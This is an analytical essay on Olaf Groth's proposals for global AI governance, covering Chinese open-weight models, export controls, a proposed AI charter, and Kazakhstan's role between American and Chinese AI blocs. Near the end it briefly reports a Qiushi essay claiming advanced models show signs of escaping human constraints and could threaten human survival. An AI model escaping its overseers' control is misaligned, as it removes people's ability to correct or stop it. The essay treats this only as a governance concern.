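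### Did Chinese AI stay at home?

In the 2018 study, Groth and colleagues doubted that Chinese companies could sell AI abroad, for two reasons. The companies' applications relied on "culturally, linguistically and geographically bound data" from behind China's internet controls. Stricter data protection in Europe and the United States would also make it harder to export products developed under Chinese standards, or to collect data in Western markets. This doubt is in tension with the same study's expectation that state control would not slow the worldwide distribution of Chinese AI.

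The more optimistic expectation has been more accurate. In October 2025 Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, said the company was using Qwen, an open-weight model made by Alibaba. One company's choice doesn't show how common the practice is, but it is evidence against the idea that Chinese AI is too culturally specific to be used abroad.

The prediction went wrong mainly because the technology changed. In 2018 a typical AI product learned from its users' behaviour, so a Chinese shopping or payment app learned about Chinese shoppers. A language model learns from text, including a great deal of English, and may also learn from other models. NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, reported that Anthropic had accused Chinese firms of using 24,000 fake accounts to take data from its models, and that OpenAI had made a similar complaint about ChatGPT. If the accusations are true, some of the data used to train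 Chinese models came from American products.

Open weights also avoid much of the privacy problem, because a company can run a downloaded model on its own servers without sending customer data to China. Data protection law is a bigger obstacle for services that a Chinese company runs itself, such as TikTok. TikTok's recommendation system became popular with young people around the world, which again counts against the cultural half of the prediction, but American politicians then spent years arguing over its access to personal data. The regulatory half therefore holds up reasonably well for services but poorly for downloadable models.

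### Rules, hardware and models

A company in Berlin can run a Chinese model on American chips under European law. The term "splinternet" is too broad here, because the rules, the hardware and the models have not divided in the same way.

Rules have divided, but along different lines from those Groth and his co-authors drew in 2021, when they thought the EU and the United States shared a vision of an open digital order. By the Paris AI summit of 2025, according to GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg, the EU's approach based on human rights clashed with American deregulation. India, South Korea and Brazil were taking their own positions, and China, Russia and several Gulf states followed a state-led model. Europe's worries about dependence have also shifted. GMF's *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership*, from the German Marshall Fund, describes a European debate on technological sovereignty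 that is largely about reliance on the United States, which complicates the advice that Europe should lean towards America.

More than 85 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a non-binding declaration on AI at the Delhi summit. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) takes the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global bodies.

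The division in hardware is more deliberate, because governments use export controls and alliances to decide who gets the best chips. The research on "techno-blocs" describes events most accurately here. But the blocs are not closed. Abhivardhan and Panda (2026), in *Chips, Code, and Control*, argue that the contest over semiconductors "has not produced a single, unified technological cold war", and that the picture of a world choosing between two sides is increasingly outdated. The United States is also trying to sell more hardware to its partners. Brookings reports that American officials at Delhi promoted exports of chips, cloud services and models as a way for other countries to gain "sovereign" capabilities. Countries that accept will have more computing power at home but still depend on American suppliers.

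Models have divided least, and the existing barriers are uneven. Anyone can download the leading Chinese models, while American developers mostly sell access to their best ones through accounts, which they can refuse or close. Western governments could still restrict Chinese models on national security grounds. That would make Groth and his colleagues partly right about export barriers, although they expected data protection to be the obstacle.

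## How would he combine competition with shared rules?

Groth and his co-authors first proposed one charter for the whole world, but their proposals have since narrowed. By 2021 they wanted rival systems to work together only on a few shared problems. Groth's recent advice is more about what individual states should build and which neighbours they should make agreements with.

### A Magna Carta for AI

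*A Magna Carta for Inclusivity and Fairness in the Global AI Economy* came out in August 2017, a year before *Solomon's Code*. In it, Groth, Nitzberg and Esposito (2017) proposed that many different groups write a charter of rights together to guide the development of AI. They worried that machines would narrow people's choices, push them into bubbles of like-minded people and discriminate against those in poor health. They compared the intelligent machine, the new "potentate", to King John of England, whom rebellious barons forced to accept limits on his power in 1215.

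That article had no plan for an institution. In *AI & Global Governance*, a blog post for the United Nations University, Groth, Nitzberg and Esposito (2018) proposed a global body to follow and discuss developments in AI. Their *Rules for Robots*, an article for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, gives the most detailed version. The body would have a research team and a congress, partly online to keep down the cost of taking part. Governments, companies, academics and non-governmental organisations would all have seats. The body could belong to the United Nations or stand alone. Groth and his co-authors wanted China, India, Russia and Nigeria to have a real say, which they thought the postwar financial institutions, such as the World Bank, could not give them.

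The congress would start from nine questions, including how to protect privacy and freedom of choice, whether people may opt out of AI, what role it should play in elections and education, and how to prevent discrimination in data. None mentions weapons or chips, so the United States and China could settle all nine and still compete as hard as before over military AI and computing power. Leaving out those subjects makes the charter easier to accept but limits how much conflict it could prevent.

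The authors say little about enforcement, and they leave open which "governance mechanisms" the world needs as part of the ninth question. The original Magna Carta is not an encouraging precedent. Its enforcement clause let 25 barons seize the king's castles if he broke his word, but within three months the pope had annulled the charter at John's request, and civil war followed. Since a machine cannot sign a charter, the parties would be the governments and companies that run the machines, and like King John, they would be the ones the charter was meant to restrain.

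### Rival systems, a few shared problems

Three years later Entsminger and colleagues no longer asked for one set of rules. They wrote that the United States, China and the European Union could each keep their own model as long as there was "a certain degree of interoperability" on global problems. They said governments should put agreement ahead of narrow geopolitical gains on public health, education and climate change, but they didn't discuss enforcement.

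The idea is attractive because governments can exchange useful data without agreeing about free speech or privacy. The authors thought that, after two years of COVID-19, all the major powers should recognise the importance of sharing certain kinds of data freely, but they did not say which kinds. The table illustrates what a minimal agreement on health data might contain, and its details are not theirs.

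| Subject | What all three would have to agree on | What each could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | One definition of a case and one way of coding it | Its own system of testing and treatment |
| Data | Totals by age and region, plus genetic sequences of the virus | Patient records, at home and under its own privacy law |
| Timing | A deadline for reporting a new outbreak | Its own chain of command for handling the outbreak |
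| Use | A ban on using the data for anything except public health | Its own rules for platforms, hospitals and insurers |

If two countries define a case differently, with one counting only positive tests and the other counting everyone with symptoms, nobody can compare their totals, however quickly the countries share them.

Under this scheme, the EU would not have to weaken its data protection law, since no patient records would leave Europe. China could keep its internet controls. The United States could go on leaving most decisions to local government. Groth described its COVID response this way in a 2023 interview with The Innovator, saying the rules were written "county by county".

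Most of this is technically easy. The deadline is the hard part, because a government that reports an outbreak early may suffer travel bans and lost trade, while one that waits can hope the outbreak dies out. The International Health Regulations already require states to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event that could become an international emergency, but they contain no penalty for states that don't. A common data format would make honest reports more useful without making governments more likely to report honestly.

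Groth said that during the pandemic governments had diverged in how they shared "ground truth", while scientists had done very well. If he is right, an agreement between laboratories might achieve more than one between governments, though a government could still order its laboratories to stop.

### From treaties to deals

The 2022 report on the data economy, by Groth and Tobias Straube with Andreas Moring and Carl Lange, is about cooperation between allies. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, Groth and his colleagues call on leaders in government, business and civil society on both sides of the Atlantic to understand how the world's data is changing, so that they can agree on objectives and strategies. The announcement of its April 2022 launch event compares data to labour or energy as a factor of production and lists pooling, trade and access as subjects for discussion. Neither the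 foundation's description nor the announcement mentions China or a means of enforcement.

An agreement between the United States and Europe ought to be easier than one that includes China, but it has become harder since 2022. In *Digital sovereignty*, a report for the Atlantic Council, Burwell and Propp (2026) describe the Trump administration's "open hostility to the EU" in 2025 and a European effort to escape dependence on both Silicon Valley and China. They warn that more conflict over technology rules could endanger a trading relationship worth $1.5 trillion. They were not assessing Groth's report, but a transatlantic data strategy requires both sides to want one, and that is now in doubt.

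*The Great Remobilization* has a wider scope and a different audience. According to Tufts University's description, Groth, Esposito and Tse want to design a smarter "operating system" for the world, and they address a new kind of "design activist leader". Groth explained the book's geopolitical argument to The Innovator a few months before it came out. He rejected the theory that China will simply rise and America simply decline. He said China was going through a "Great Wobble": lockdowns had hurt the economy and caused discontent, the government was taking power from technology tycoons, and the population was about to shrink. America had serious troubles too, although he still rated its economy, armed forces and science above China's. Because both countries were fragile, he thought that exaggerated fear was dangerous and that both needed "steady, rational hands".

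Groth asked whether China's best technologists would leave once Beijing made it harder for them to get rich. Beijing's shift has not held back Chinese AI in the way he thought it might. Enough of them stayed, or came back, to build the best open-weight models in the world. His broader warning against assuming that China or the US will follow a steady course still looks sensible.

His practical advice was mostly for companies. They should build up suppliers in countries such as India, Indonesia and Vietnam, without necessarily leaving China, and their leaders should learn to make deals across rival camps. On cybersecurity, he wanted organisations to share what they know about threats, because none can keep out every attacker on its own.

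Deals like these need no outside enforcer because each party stays in for as long as it benefits, but this also limits what they can cover. Two companies can agree to exchange warnings about hackers because both would otherwise lose money. They have much less reason to agree on protecting people outside the deal, who are the people a charter of rights is supposed to protect.

### Smaller powers as brokers

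In the "G2+X" world that Groth described in 2023, second-tier states work with different powers on different issues. Kazakhstan has become his main example. In May 2025 he visited its Institute of Smart Systems and Artificial Intelligence to discuss strategy and global trends (ISSAI, 2025). That October he spoke to the president's AI council about making the country more competitive, according to Cambrian Futures' *Dr. Olaf Groth addresses the Artificial Intelligence Development Council of Kazakhstan* (2025).

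His most specific proposal came a year later, in an interview with The Astana Times reported by Aida Haidar (2026), *AI Could Make Kazakhstan Regional Orchestrator, Says AI Strategist Olaf Groth*. He said Kazakhstan could become "the orchestrator and the unifier of the region", citing its progress in digital government, its natural resources and its position on transit routes. He wanted a Central Asian data accord, under which countries would trade data while protecting privacy, national control and national security. Kazakhstan would then put its own AI into this market "as the engine".

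A regional accord has a better chance than a world charter because it needs fewer signatures and no superpower has to give anything up. It could also show larger countries how to exchange data under different national laws. But an orchestrator is supposed to be useful to everyone, and a country that sells AI into the market it organises has its own interest in the rules. Kazakhstan's neighbours may ask why their data should improve Kazakh products. Groth told the newspaper that leading the region would give Kazakhstan more economic and political weight. That is a good argument for the Kazakh government, but it will probably persuade Uzbekistan's less.

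Kazakhstan has already shown that a smaller power can work with both superpowers. In the summer of 2026 it signed the Pax Silica declaration, an American initiative on AI and supply-chain security. About three weeks later it helped found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Kazakhstan was the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories that also belonged to WAICO, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published that October by the British defence think tank RUSI.

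This fits Groth's prediction about switching clubs very well, though the RUSI article discusses Kazakhstan's policy and does not respond to Groth. It is weaker evidence that Kazakhstan can act as a broker. A state that belongs to both clubs gets technology from both and a say in the rules, but a broker would also have to bring the two sides closer together, and Kazakhstan's double membership does not show that it has done so.

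Kazakhstan also has limited bargaining power. RUSI reports that both national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and that the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. Developers built the two flagship Kazakh-language models on weights published by the American company Meta. A planned $10 billion data centre at Ekibastuz, with 100,000 processors, depends on an American developer and on Nvidia. China supplies other parts of the system. If Washington made access to chips conditional on leaving WAICO, Kazakhstan would have a hard time refusing.

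Harvard's Belfer Center published a similar assessment in April 2026, calling Kazakhstan a "lightweight" by conventional measures of power but an important "connector" because of its location. That seems about right for AI too, since Kazakhstan can be a useful place for rivals to meet but can't make them agree.

### Can states build their own AI and still share rules?

Groth warns against a divided digital world, but he advises governments to build more of their own digital infrastructure. In *Handelsblatt* in August 2025, he called for compute sovereignty for Germany and a working European data market. In May 2026, he urged states to build computing infrastructure and strengthen their digital sovereignty, according to Cambrian Futures' *The nations that act now will shape the rules of AI* (2026).

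The best argument that these positions are compatible is that a government can only keep promises about systems it controls. Suppose every hospital in a country stores its records with one foreign cloud company. The government can sign an agreement on how to handle other countries' health data, but the company or its home government may decide what happens to that data. With some computing power of its own, the country can honour the agreement or walk away from a bad one.

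Satellite navigation shows that this can work, since Europe's own system is compatible with GPS. A European data market could also reduce fragmentation by joining up 27 national markets. Entsminger and colleagues insisted in 2021 that measures to widen access to technology should respect each country's plans for growth. In an essay published by CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, the goal for states like Kazakhstan is "Sovereignty without isolation, and integration without dependency".

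The objection is that a policy can be sensible for one state but harmful when every state adopts it. A government that has spent billions on data centres wants customers for them, so it has a reason to make its ministries use them, then its hospitals and banks, and eventually to stop data from leaving the country. Its neighbours then have a reason to do the same, and a splinternet can develop even if none of these governments wants one.

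*Digital Disintegration* makes the related argument that the techno-blocs states form in the name of sovereignty replace multilateral cooperation instead of supporting it. The argument is about AI governance in general, not Groth specifically, but it applies to his advice.

Some of the strongest evidence against him comes from his own earlier work. In their 2018 blog post, Groth and colleagues wrote that members of the new global body would have to accept that innovation, openness and equity "outweighed issues of sovereignty and national interests". Eight years later he was telling governments to strengthen their digital sovereignty, advice that starts from national interests. This is a change of position, though a reasonable one given how much less governments now trust each other.

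The two are compatible if a state uses its sovereignty to build some capacity of its own, while adopting open standards and letting foreign suppliers compete, but they conflict if it keeps data in and competitors out. Groth's Central Asian accord is meant to be open, since data would cross borders, but it also has a national security safeguard. A government can use such an exception to block almost any transfer it dislikes.

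### Would rivals keep to the rules?

A rival could sign an agreement and then cheat. In the 2021 article, Entsminger and colleagues respond to this risk by keeping the agreement small. They accept that competition will "loom large" in any negotiation, so they limit the first steps to problems that hurt everyone. This is a decent answer for climate data, because a country gains little by falsifying it, but a poor one where cheating brings an advantage. A government that secretly ignored a limit on military AI might gain a lead over everyone who respected it, and the proposals contain no penalty to deter it.

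It is also hard to tell whether a country is complying. The research team in *Rules for Robots* would track developments around the world, which might bring some violations to light, but the authors don't give it a right to inspect anything. They also expect the team to struggle to hire good people, because internet companies were paying AI specialists several million dollars a year.

They describe American judges who used software to help set bail but could not explain how it had reached a given result. If a court cannot explain its software, its government will struggle to prove to a foreign inspector that the software is fair, even if it is. Groth, Nitzberg and the computer scientist Stuart Russell came closer to a method in a 2019 *Wired* article that proposed trials for algorithms like those used for drugs. Such trials could test what a system does without explaining how it works, but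 a rival would still have to hand over the system and use the same version afterwards.

The most serious objection is that writing the rules is part of the competition. Whoever hosts the institution and drafts the standards can favour their own companies and their own view of what AI is for. Groth and his co-authors anticipated this, pointing to the Asian infrastructure bank run from Beijing and warning that without an inclusive global body, countries might form "parallel institutions" and organise themselves into clubs.

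WAICO looks a lot like what they feared. RUSI reports that 29 governments signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Of these, only Kazakhstan had also joined Pax Silica. The comparison isn't exact, because Pax Silica is more about supply chains and security than general rules for AI, and both groups evidently allow members to belong to the other. Still, this is one of the better forecasts in Groth's work.

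The remedy that Groth, Nitzberg and Esposito proposed might not have worked. They assumed that China would be less likely to build its own institutions if others gave it a proper voice, and nobody has tested that. The remedy is also harder to achieve now, because their proposed body would need both the United States and China as members. The US government still opposed formal global bodies at the time of the Delhi summit in February 2026, and five months later China had one of its own.

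There is some sign that the two countries share an interest in keeping AI under human control. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could even threaten human survival. The essay is neither a reply to Groth nor an offer to accept inspections. But a danger to both countries is the kind of problem on which rivals would cooperate, according to the 2021 article, and a government has less reason to cheat if it believes that cheating could destroy it too. Groth's proposals barely address this danger. The 2021 article does not mention it, and the closest the nine questions for the congress come is one reference to the "containment" of AI.
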